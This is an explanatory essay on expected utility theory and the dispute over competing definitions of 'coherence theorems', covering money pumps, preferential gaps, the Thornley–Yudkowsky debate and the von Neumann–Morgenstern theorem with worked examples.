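# What counts as a coherence theorem: the competing definitions and the theorems they include or exclude

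## Preferences, expected utility and dominated strategies

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Many people find this sensible, but it is harder to explain why every competent decision-maker, including an artificial one, should have to decide this way, or at least behave as if it did.

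Writing about AI often appeals to "coherence theorems". In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point to the same core properties. He thought they made probabilities and utility functions the obvious framework for thinking about a very capable machine. Arbital, the online reference site for which he wrote the essay, has an entry called *Coherence theorems* that lists several, including results by Abraham Wald, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and by Richard Cox. In 2023 a critic reviewed theorems of this kind and concluded that there are no coherence theorems. The critic and the writers under criticism were considering much the same mathematics, but they disagreed about what a theorem has to prove to count as a coherence theorem. That dispute depends on a few ideas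 from decision theory.

### Preference, lotteries and utility

Decision theory begins with how an agent (whoever or whatever does the choosing) compares options. The agent *weakly prefers* A to B if it finds A at least as good as B. It *strictly prefers* A to B if it finds A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A. It is *indifferent* between them if it finds each at least as good as the other.

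People disagree about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states. Arbital uses a similar definition: an agent prefers one pizza topping to another if it takes the first when offered a slice of each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. The difference matters for completeness, discussed below.

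A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that better-liked options get higher numbers. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 record that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because at this stage only the order counts. Such numbers can't be used for averaging, because changing them can reverse which average is higher even when the order stays the same. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. At even chances, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is higher than the first pair's.

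Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, introduced *lotteries* to get numbers that one can sensibly average. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a given probability. We can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, then adjust the probability until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4.

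The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_{o} p_L(o)\,u(o)$$

For the lottery just described, this gives (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4, the same as the utility of Bangkok, as it should. If a travel agent offers an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, the expected utility is only 1/2, and a traveller who maximizes expected utility will keep the ticket to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is 9/10 instead, the expected utility rises to 9/10, and the same traveller will take the gamble.

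The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had received 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have received 4, and every choice between lotteries would have been the same. Utility in this sense is therefore not a quantity of pleasure, and there is no fact about how much of it the traveller has. The procedure also assumed that the traveller compares lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions on preferences, their axioms, under which that assumption holds.

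### Representation

Writers in this area usually claim only that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, which is much weaker than claiming that the agent computes expected utilities. As Gustafsson (2022) states the theory in *Money-Pump Arguments*, there is some function u such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility, calculated with u, is at least as high. The existence of such a function leaves open what goes on inside the agent. According to the Encyclopedia.com reference article *Decision Theory*, rational people likewise act as if they maximize expected utility, and they need not even have the concept of it.

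A person's decisions can fit a consistent price on a life even if the person never used one to decide. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Robert, who runs a hospital with a budget of 100 million dollars. Robert doesn't value money for itself and wants to save as many lives as the budget allows. If he succeeds, his decisions will look as if he put a consistent price on a life, because otherwise he could have saved more people by moving money to purchases that saved more lives per dollar. The pattern may be slightly imperfect if some options are too large for the remaining budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and rejects every option that costs more than 600,000, and no option falls in between. An observer could then describe his decisions with any price between those two figures. Robert himself may find pricing lives repugnant, and may have just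 rearranged the budget until he could find no way to save anyone else.

### Dominated strategies and money pumps

Robert's case illustrates the idea behind many arguments for expected utility, that an agent who can't be described as maximizing expected utility must be wasting something. An agent wastes something in this sense when it follows a *dominated strategy*, which is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

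In Yudkowsky's essay, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples and the same number of oranges as if she had never traded. If she likes apples at all, she is worse off, however much she likes oranges. Arguments from dominance are so appealing because they show that an agent fails by its own standards, without relying on an outsider's view of what is worth having.

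A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have had. The best-known kind exploits circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom, but pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and he accepts each time. He ends up with the mushroom slice he would have had anyway and one penny less, so keeping that slice dominates making the three trades.

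No utility function fits these preferences, since onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. The eater's preferences violate *transitivity*, the property that if an agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then the agent finds A at least as good as C. Any of the six ways to rank the three toppings without ties would have saved him the penny, so the argument doesn't determine which topping he should like best.

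The example proves less than it first seems to, because it assumes that the eater can trade toppings against money and that, however many trades he has already made, he would still give up some small sum for the next improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes this way of combining two kinds of good as controversial. Yudkowsky answers one version of the worry by choosing a case where the preference is stronger than a taste in toppings, such as the wish not to have one's house burn down.

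Foresight is a more serious problem. Suppose the eater knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trading stops as soon as he refuses one. He can then see that if he takes the onion slice, he will swap it for mushroom. Trading pineapple for onion therefore amounts to trading pineapple for mushroom, which he does not want. So he refuses the onion and keeps the pineapple, having paid one penny for a slice he thought was worth it. Gustafsson considers the standard pump unconvincing for this reason. In his view, a money-pump argument has force only if the agent knows the whole sequence of offers beforehand, because losing to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. He constructs other sequences that, he argues, exploit agents with circular preferences even when they look ahead.

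One can also remove the cycle in the pizza eater's preferences by redescribing the options. If "mushroom when onion was the alternative" and "mushroom when pineapple was the alternative" count as different options, the three toppings become six options and the preferences no longer form a cycle. But if anyone may redescribe options this way whenever a problem arises, then every agent maximizes expected utility under some description and the theory rules out nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns in its entry on decision theory. A claim that some agent *cannot* be represented as maximizing expected utility therefore presupposes some limit on how finely options may be distinguished.

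### Completeness and preferential gaps

The pizza eater had too many preferences to fit on one scale, but an agent can also have too few. *Completeness* is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preferences are just choices, completeness holds almost automatically, because an agent that must choose will choose something. The axiom is easier to doubt if preferences are judgments, because an agent might not have formed a judgment about the two options, or might have no way to form one.

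The doubt depends on there being two ways to lack a strict preference, which can be distinguished by adding a small amount of money to one option. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If we add an eleventh bill to the first pot, she will take that pot every time, which shows that she was indifferent between the original two.

Suppose she is now offered either a Fabergé egg or the return of her long-lost wedding album. Again she may have no preference. It would be odd if adding a dollar to the egg decided the question, and quite possibly she would still have no preference, even though she would certainly prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. A lack of preference between two options that survives a slight improvement or worsening of one of them is called a *preferential gap*. The example comes from the same critic who denied that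 there are coherence theorems.

Completeness rules out gaps of this kind, and representing preferences with a utility function also rules them out. Suppose some utility function described her preferences. She prefers neither the egg nor the album, so they must have the same utility. She prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so the egg plus a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg, and hence than the album. She should then strictly prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, but she does not, so no such function exists. We can still describe her with several rankings, some with the album on top and some with both versions of the egg above it, and credit her with a strict preference only where all the rankings agree. That description is orderly, but it no longer has her maximizing a single utility function.

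Gustafsson builds the test of resistance to small changes into his treatment of gaps because, without it, calling something a gap would have no practical meaning. If we took an agent that satisfies expected utility theory and relabelled all its indifferences as gaps, it would be no easier to exploit than before. The test also partly answers those who care only about behavior. An agent that sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album might be indifferent or might have a gap, but if its picks still vary after the extra dollar is added, indifference describes them poorly.

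Gaps in a person's preferences can have different causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that more thought or information would resolve in exactly one way, those that could be resolved in several ways, and those that nothing would resolve. Its possible example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Many philosophers think rationality permits such gaps because it governs the judgments people make but does not require them to make any. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that a person *could* fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules. Gustafsson defends completeness itself as a requirement of rationality, and whether an agent with gaps can be exploited remains in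 dispute.

### Theorems and their application

A theorem is a conclusion proved from stated assumptions. For example, for any finite set of options, a utility function that matches an agent's ranking exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. One direction is easy to prove. If the ranking has no gaps and no circles, you can line the options up from worst to best, with ties side by side, and number the places. The theorem holds whatever actual agents are like. The woman with the egg and the album fails its condition, so she is not a counterexample.

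To apply a theorem to a real agent, one must also argue that the agent meets the theorem's assumptions, because the proof cannot establish that. Money-pump arguments attempt this, but they rest on their own assumptions about which trades are on offer and how the agent plans. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his essay does not establish that real agents meet the assumptions. In a footnote he describes his demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and he concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

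Forecasting how an advanced AI will behave requires yet another premise, that the AI will in fact satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson argues that *rational* agents satisfy them, but a requirement of rationality can hold even if every existing agent violates it. Arbital's reason for expecting compliance is that whatever process made the system so capable will also have removed the self-defeating behavior that humans could notice. Its forecast is that such a system will *probably* look to us as if it had consistent utilities and beliefs. This argument rests on an empirical conjecture about how machines become capable, which a reader could doubt while accepting every proof on Arbital's list.

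## Three definitions of a coherence theorem

Arbital lists four coherence theorems. Checking whether all four belong on the list requires a definition, and few writers on AI give one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gave one in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong in which he concluded that no such theorems exist. Several readers mostly accepted his account of what the individual theorems prove but rejected his definition and defended two others.

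### The narrow definition

On Thornley's definition, a coherence theorem must state that any agent not representable as maximizing expected utility is "liable to pursue strategies that are dominated by some other available strategy". He treats "money-pumping", "Dutch books" and "shooting oneself in the foot" as roughly equivalent to pursuing a dominated strategy, except that in a money pump or a Dutch book someone else gains what the agent loses.

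Because of the word "liable", the claim Thornley attacks is only that, for every agent not representable as an expected utility maximizer, there is at least one situation in which it will pursue a dominated strategy. That situation need never arise. One commenter took him to be attacking the claim that every sufficiently advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and objected that almost nobody believes this. A very powerful AI could satisfy all the axioms except in one tiny matter that never comes up. No utility function would then describe its preferences, but nothing important would follow. Thornley replied that he was attacking the weaker claim. That AI is no counterexample to it if somebody could in principle exploit that exception. A counterexample would have to be an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility and that nobody could exploit in any situation, and Thornley thinks some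 agents with preferential gaps are like that.

The definition also limits what a theorem may assume, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worked out in discussion with Thornley. A coherence theorem in Thornley's sense can assume only that the agent avoids dominated strategies, and must derive a utility function from that. A theorem that also assumes complete preferences fails the definition, because it does not apply to agents with preferential gaps, which are not expected utility maximizers.

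Thornley says he is following earlier authors, and he quotes fourteen papers and posts in an appendix. Most of them make the connection he describes. The earliest is by Steve Omohundro, who in 2007 claimed to derive expected utility from avoiding "vulnerabilities". *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* refers to a family of theorems showing that agents without coherent probabilities and a consistent utility function "will exhibit qualitatively destructive behavior". AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that an entity that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory "is susceptible to losing things that it values". Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) says that non-maximizers will make strictly worse choices by their own lights, "at least in some situations, though they may not arise",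 a qualification that matches Thornley's "liable" almost exactly.

The appendix is better evidence that people made the claim than that they called it a theorem. AI Impacts and Grace both write of coherence *arguments*, and an argument can rely on background assumptions that a theorem would have to state. One of the quotations even points in the opposite direction if you take it literally. It comes from a post called *Money-pumping: the axiomatic approach*, which tells readers that they are vulnerable to money pumps "only to the extent" that they deviate from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This promises safety to agents that satisfy the axioms, but it leaves open whether agents that violate them are in any danger. (The post goes on to warn that other decision theories are "bad for your wealth", so its author probably meant both.)

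### The penalty definition

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gives a looser formula, in which all the theorems have the form "If you are not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", followed by "we can view you as having coherence property Y". Arbital's entry opens with nearly the same idea, but with X and Y swapped: what an agent believes or does "must be viewable as consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens". Neither formula mentions expected utility, and both leave the harm and the property unspecified. The harm might be a set of bets that is sure to lose money, and the property might be only that the agent's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

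The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a small theorem that fits this definition. Take a finite set of possible worlds, and let $A(w_i, w_j)$ be the amount the agent would pay to move from world $w_i$ to world $w_j$, with a negative number if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose no round trip through the worlds, ending where it began, ever costs the agent a positive total. Then

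$$A(w_1,w_2)>0 \ \text{ and } \ A(w_2,w_3)>0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad A(w_3,w_1)<0.$$

The proof is that if $A(w_3,w_1)$ were zero or more, the trip from $w_1$ to $w_2$ to $w_3$ and back would cost a positive total, which we assumed never happens. So an agent that nobody can pump in this way does not have the pizza eater's circular preferences. Thornley accepted that this was a theorem, but it isn't a coherence theorem in his sense. It rules out cycles but leaves open how the agent ranks lotteries. It also assumes that the agent has a price for every move between worlds, which, as its author pointed out, builds in completeness.

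Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's formula against Thornley's and thought it significant that the formula is not fully formal, since someone has to judge what counts as shooting yourself in the foot. This flexibility lets the definition cover theorems about different kinds of harm, but it also leaves unclear which theorems qualify. If violating an axiom is itself a way to shoot yourself in the foot, then every theorem with axioms about preference has a penalty, and the definition no longer distinguishes coherence theorems from other theorems about preference.

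John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more demanding account in his LessWrong review of Yudkowsky's essay. In his rough summary of the main coherence theorems, any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer under some probabilistic model or "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner", meaning that it could have had more of some resource without giving up any other. This summary has the form of a penalty theorem, but it is very close to the narrow definition because the property is expected utility maximization and the claim covers any system. Thornley quotes it in his appendix.

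Wentworth also called it debatable whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem. He stressed that it takes probabilities as given, while the theorems he considered primary, including Savage's and the complete-class theorem, derive them. But Savage's theorem doesn't quite fit Wentworth's own summary. It does derive the agent's probabilities, but as Thornley notes, it makes no reference to dominated strategies, so it can't show that anyone throws away resources. Wentworth thought that the "real" coherence theorem had yet to be discovered.

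### The broad definition

After discussing penalties, Arbital introduces "another class of coherence theorems". If an agent's decisions or beliefs have certain coherence properties, "we can map it onto mathematical structure Y". The entry's example is an agent that tracks its beliefs as log odds instead of probabilities. If the order in which the agent sees two pieces of evidence doesn't affect its final beliefs, and it meets some further conditions, a theorem shows that its log odds can be translated into ordinary probabilities. An agent whose final beliefs do depend on the order may be strange, but the theorem doesn't show that it suffers any loss.

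One of Thornley's critics put the same idea more generally, loosely defining coherence theorems as those that derive some property of an agent from the principles it follows. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem qualifies, since its axioms are principles and representability by expected utility is a property.

Both of Arbital's definitions are needed to cover its own list of theorems. Wald's complete-class theorem involves a penalty (a dominated strategy), as do the Dutch book arguments (a certain loss or a missed certain gain), but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Cox's theorem do not. The change of definition is explicit in the Arbital entry, whereas Yudkowsky's essay changes definitions without notice. His examples of "professional-grade" coherence theorems are Cox's theorem, which has no penalty, and the complete-class theorem, which has one. A little later he adds the converse,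 that if we can't see your behavior as having the shape of expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot", which is the narrow definition. People on all sides of the later argument could therefore quote the essay in their favor.

Some of Thornley's critics wanted the broad definition, but one complained that Thornley doesn't seem to realize that representation theorems differ from coherence theorems. On that view, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not a coherence theorem, so pointing out that it has no penalty for violating its axioms does not refute anyone.

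### How the definitions nest

Every theorem that meets the narrow definition meets the penalty definition, and every theorem that meets the penalty definition meets the broad one. A penalty theorem has the form "if an agent lacks property S, it incurs penalty C". This is logically equivalent to "if an agent does not incur C, it has S". Avoiding C is now a principle that the agent follows, and S is a property that it provably has, which is all the broad definition requires. To get a narrow theorem, let C be liability to dominated strategies, let S be representability as an expected utility maximizer, and allow no other assumptions. In symbols:

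$$\text{narrow} \subseteq \text{penalty} \subseteq \text{broad}$$

Each definition excludes some theorems that the broader ones include. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem meets only the broad definition, because it doesn't show that violating its axioms carries a penalty. The theorem about round trips does show a penalty, so it meets the middle definition, but it falls outside the narrow one because it doesn't establish expected utility maximization. If Thornley is right, no theorem meets the narrow definition, and people using different definitions can truthfully say that there are no coherence theorems or that there are many.

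The broad definition includes too much. It covers the simple result that a utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, and the converse of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, that expected utility maximizers satisfy the axioms. It even covers Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, if we count an electorate as an agent. Arrow proved that if a method for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates satisfies a few reasonable-looking conditions, then one voter's strict preferences always prevail. The theorem fits the broad definition because it derives a property from principles, even though that property, dictatorship, is not a form of coherence.

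The definition also admits theorems about agents that don't maximize expected utility. Commenters on Thornley's essay discussed a theorem that doesn't assume completeness and represents the agent with a set of utility functions instead of just one. If this counts as a coherence theorem, the existence of coherence theorems is no evidence for expected utility in particular.

The commenter who proposed the broad definition suggested that such theorems are useful because, if the principles seem like good ones to have, we are justified in expecting the property, and if the property seems too strong, we have to reject one of the principles. One could therefore reserve the name for theorems whose principles are attractive, though that is a judgment about agents, which mathematicians can't settle by proving more theorems.

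### Coherence outside the AI debate

Decision theorists were using the word "coherence" before any of these essays were written. Bruno de Finetti called betting odds coherent if nobody could use them to guarantee a loss for the person offering them, which is close to the penalty definition. In *What were you thinking?*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) consider officials or fund managers who decide on behalf of other people and must defend their decisions. They call a set of decisions coherent if a single decision model, with a single account of the uncertainty, can justify all of them together.

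Their example is a fund manager who faces two possible long-run effects of global warming. Measured in utility, option b yields 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, option f yields 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and option d yields 0.4 in both. The manager says each option is worth 0.4 to her. No single probability for the first case fits all three values. If b is worth 0.4, the first case must have probability 0.4, but then f is worth 0.6.

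A skeptic can also use a trade to show the problem. He buys half of b and half of f from her at her own valuations, paying 0.2 for each half. Together the halves yield 0.5 whatever happens, but she sold them for 0.4.

The general result behind the example is a version of what economists call the fundamental theorem of finance. Let option $a$ yield $x_{as}$ in state $s$, and let the manager value it at $c_a$. Some single probability distribution justifies all her valuations if and only if there are no numbers $\lambda_a$, positive or negative, for which

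$$\sum_a \lambda_a c_a > \sum_a \lambda_a x_{as} \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

The skeptic's trade corresponds to weights of −1/2 on b, −1/2 on f and 1 on d. The left side is then 0 and the right side is −0.1 in both states.

The manager can answer that she never had one probability she could trust. She thinks the chance of the first case lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and she values each option at its lowest expected utility within that range. Under this rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, b, f and d are each worth exactly 0.4. The skeptic's package is worth 0.5 to her, so she would refuse to sell it for 0.4. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that some set of probabilities justifies a list of valuations in this way if and only if the inequality has no solution in which *at most one weight is negative*. The skeptic's weights had two negative numbers, so they do not rule out this defense.

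They call this theorem their coherence result. It links the absence of a kind of domination to a mathematical structure, as the penalty definition requires, but the structure is not ordinary expected utility. Whether the manager is coherent depends on which combinations of trades the skeptic may use against her, and the penalty definition doesn't settle this because it leaves "sense X" blank. Even the version with a single probability doesn't meet the narrow definition, because it assumes a manager who can already put a number on every option, which an agent with preferential gaps can't do.

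### Is the dispute only about words?

Many replies to Thornley treated his conclusion as a quibble. One commenter drew an analogy with Arrow's theorem. By the same reasoning, the commenter wrote, one could publish an essay called "There are no voting impossibility theorems", define such theorems as ones that force known tradeoffs on *all* voting systems, show that the theorems' assumptions don't always hold, and accuse everyone who had ever mentioned voting impossibility theorems of an error. People who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed. The commenter chose this example on purpose, believing that the voting theorems do have gaps, for instance where lotteries decide the outcome, and that the right response is to write about those gaps rather than deny that the theorems exist.

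The analogy is a stronger objection to Thornley's title than to his essay. Another commenter replied that the imaginary voting critic would be partly right, because Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable instead of ranking them. If people had been citing Arrow as proof that a deep fact about elections forces every important one to use a defective procedure, it would be useful to point out that Arrow proved no such thing. The commenter admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because approval voting is a known and decent system, while nobody can point to a friendly AI of the corresponding kind.

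Thornley offered to give up the term "coherence theorems", which would help show how much of the dispute is verbal. He wrote that critics could reserve the term for whatever rough category they liked, as long as they agreed that no theorem has the content in his definition. He also had no objection to the claim that there are theorems relevant to the coherence of agents.

That nearly settled the dispute for some critics. The commenter with the round-trip theorem called the narrow definition weird, agreed that nothing satisfies it, and concluded after several exchanges that he and Thornley agreed on the facts. But the commenter who insisted on separating representation theorems from coherence theorems did not accept the offer, arguing that money-pump arguments for transitivity and completeness, combined with the complete-class theorem, yield at least one coherence theorem of the kind Thornley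 said did not exist. Thornley answered that the money-pump arguments establish less than transitivity and do not establish completeness. This disagreement is about what the arguments prove, so agreeing on a definition would not resolve it.

### Did earlier authors misdescribe the theorems?

Thornley also complained about the scholarship. The mistake had gone uncorrected for more than a decade, although to find it, Thornley wrote, "we only have to look up what cited 'coherence theorems' actually say".

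The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was unfair to people summarizing mathematics in English. A theorem's assumptions are often in its definitions. The round-trip theorem, for example, assumes completeness by defining the function $A$ for every pair of worlds. A one-sentence summary can't include every assumption, so an author has to choose the ones that matter to the audience, and readers shouldn't infer from an omission that the author has misunderstood the theorem. The commenter would have been more sympathetic to advice that alignment researchers highlight completeness, though he thought it more important to say that the AI must have preferences or goals at all.

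Thornley agreed that summaries often have to leave things out, but argued that anyone who had the complete-class theorem in mind could have added a few words restricting the claim to agents with complete and transitive preferences. They probably also wouldn't have cited Cox or Savage. The point about citations is hard to answer. A missing condition might be an innocent abbreviation, but Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief and involves no dominated strategies, so no added condition would make it show that non-maximizers are exploitable. It belongs on a list of coherence theorems only under the broad definition, and then the list as a whole can't support the claim about exploitability.

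A later reviewer on LessWrong objected instead that the essay attacks a "weak man", a poor version of the case for expected utility that its better defenders don't rely on. Thornley replied that, weak man or not, the argument as he stated it had long been prominent on LessWrong. The quotations in his appendix support this, at least for the claim that non-maximizers are exploitable. They don't show that the people quoted would have defended the claim if asked about preferential gaps.

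### Thornley's dilemma

When a critic proposed Yudkowsky's formula as the better definition, Thornley answered with a dilemma. Fill in X and Y however you like. Either there is no theorem of that form, or there is one but it cannot do its job in the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. The theorems discussed so far illustrate this:

| Harm the agent avoids (X) | Property it must have (Y) | Is there such a theorem? | What the argument about AI still lacks |
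|---|---|---|---|
| Any dominated strategy | Representable as maximizing expected utility | No, according to Thornley | Nothing about the agent's preferences |
| Bets that guarantee a net loss | Degrees of belief that obey the probability axioms | Yes | Any constraint on preferences |
| Paying to go round in a circle | No circular willingness to pay | Yes | Any constraint on how the agent ranks lotteries |
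| A dominated policy, given complete and transitive preferences | Maximizes expected utility under some probabilities | Yes | A reason to think preferences will be complete |

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that theorems typically have the form "suppose X, then Y", so it seemed odd to deny money-pump arguments the name because they make assumptions. Thornley replied that a theorem's author doesn't have to believe its "if" part. For example, "If James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is married. So one can turn a money-pump argument into a theorem by moving its assumptions into the "if" part, but, as with any theorem, someone still has to argue that advanced AI meets those assumptions.

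The critic who had proposed Yudkowsky's formula was not troubled by the dilemma, arguing that "coherence theorems" names a rough category and that its definition shouldn't "bake in the validity of arguments built on top" of those theorems. The critic is right about definitions. We still call Arrow's result an impossibility theorem even though people draw bad conclusions from it. Thornley replied that he was concerned with the premise of an argument, and that it is a problem if every reading of a premise makes it either false or too weak for the conclusion. He is right too, and the two points are compatible. We can keep the broad name, but the argument about AI still needs a premise that is true and strong enough to support its conclusion.

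Thornley's dilemma assumes that a theorem must establish the conclusion by itself. Wentworth thought the real justification for expected utility was the variety of theorems and other results that all seem to point in a similar direction, rather than any one theorem. Yudkowsky compared the theorems to spotlights shining on the same structure. This kind of evidence doesn't require a theorem that meets the narrow definition, and the dilemma doesn't refute it.

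The strength of the evidence depends on whether the theorems are independent of each other at the point in dispute, and those on Arbital's list are not. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has completeness as an axiom. Wald's theorem, as the entry states it, starts from "a quantitative utility function on outcomes", so its agent has no gaps between outcomes. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments are about beliefs and odds. Even if all four support expected utility, they give no evidence that an agent with preferential gaps is making a mistake.

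## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms for preferences over lotteries. They showed that an agent can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four.

### The four axioms

Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be any lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. $X \succsim Y$ means that the agent weakly prefers $X$ to $Y$, $X \succ Y$ means that it strictly prefers $X$, and $X \sim Y$ means that it is indifferent. The lottery $pX + (1-p)Z$ yields a ticket for $X$ with probability $p$ and a ticket for $Z$ otherwise.

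| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$ | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$ | If $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, and $Y$ as $Z$, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$. |
| Independence | For $0<p<1$: $X \succsim Y$ if and only if $pX+(1-p)Z \succsim pY+(1-p)Z$ | Mixing the same chance of the same third lottery into both options leaves the preference unchanged. |
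| Continuity | If $X \succsim Y \succsim Z$, then $pX+(1-p)Z \sim Y$ for some $p$ | Some gamble between the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in the middle. |

The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o).$$

The proof is settled. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* divides it into three parts: that $u$ exists, that it is unique in a certain sense, and that every expected utility maximizer satisfies the axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

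Different authors state the axioms differently. The table uses the form of continuity in Abram Demski's Alignment Forum entry on the theorem. Thornley's version concerns any three lotteries ranked from best to worst. Mixing a small enough chance of the worst into the best leaves it better than the middle one, and mixing a small enough chance of the best into the worst leaves it worse than the middle one. Given the other three axioms, the two versions are equivalent. The lecture notes *Utility Theory* list six axioms, with two in place of independence and an extra one called decomposability, which requires the agent to judge a lottery only by the final probability of each outcome. The four-axiom version builds this requirement into its notation by treating a lottery over lotteries as an ordinary lottery. That notation can't represent the preferences of a gambler who enjoys suspense and prefers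 a half chance of a half chance of a prize to a single quarter chance, so the theorem excludes this gambler before the four axioms are applied.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, whereas Savage's theorem derives them along with the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* cites von Neumann and Morgenstern as interpreting the probabilities as objective chances, not as degrees of belief. So their theorem covers a choice between roulette bets, but it covers a decision about whether to carry an umbrella only if we first supply a probability of rain.

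### Building the utility function

The construction starts as it did for the traveller's three cities. Suppose an agent can receive 100 dollars, 40 dollars or nothing, and we assign utility 1 to 100 dollars and utility 0 to nothing. To find the utility of 40 dollars, we compare receiving it for certain with a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. If the agent is indifferent when $p$ is 0.6, then 40 dollars has a utility of 0.6.

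With this number and the axioms, we can predict choices the agent has not yet made. Let $L$ be a lottery that pays 40 dollars or nothing at even odds, and let $M$ pay 100 dollars with probability 0.35 and otherwise nothing. The agent is indifferent between 40 dollars and a 0.6 chance of 100 dollars, so by independence we can replace the 40 dollars in $L$ with that chance. $L$ is therefore equivalent to a 0.3 chance of 100 dollars, and the agent must prefer $M$.

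$M$ offers a 0.35 chance of the same prize. The two gambles differ only in a slice of probability 0.05, where $M$ pays 100 dollars and the other pays nothing, so by independence again the agent prefers $M$ to the 0.3 chance. By transitivity it must therefore prefer $M$ to $L$. Expected utility gives the same answer:

$$EU(L) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.3, \qquad EU(M) = 0.35 \times 1 = 0.35.$$

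An agent that cared only about the average payout would also have chosen $M$, which pays 35 dollars on average against 20 for $L$. If we lower the chance in $M$ to 0.25, it still pays more on average, at 25 dollars, but its expected utility is 0.25, so our agent must now choose $L$.

The same swap works for any lottery. For each outcome $o$, the agent is indifferent between $o$ and a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability $u(o)$ and the worst outcome otherwise. Replacing every outcome in the lottery with its matching gamble produces an equivalent gamble on only the best and worst outcomes. The total chance of the best outcome in that gamble is $\sum_o p(o)\,u(o)$, which is the lottery's expected utility.

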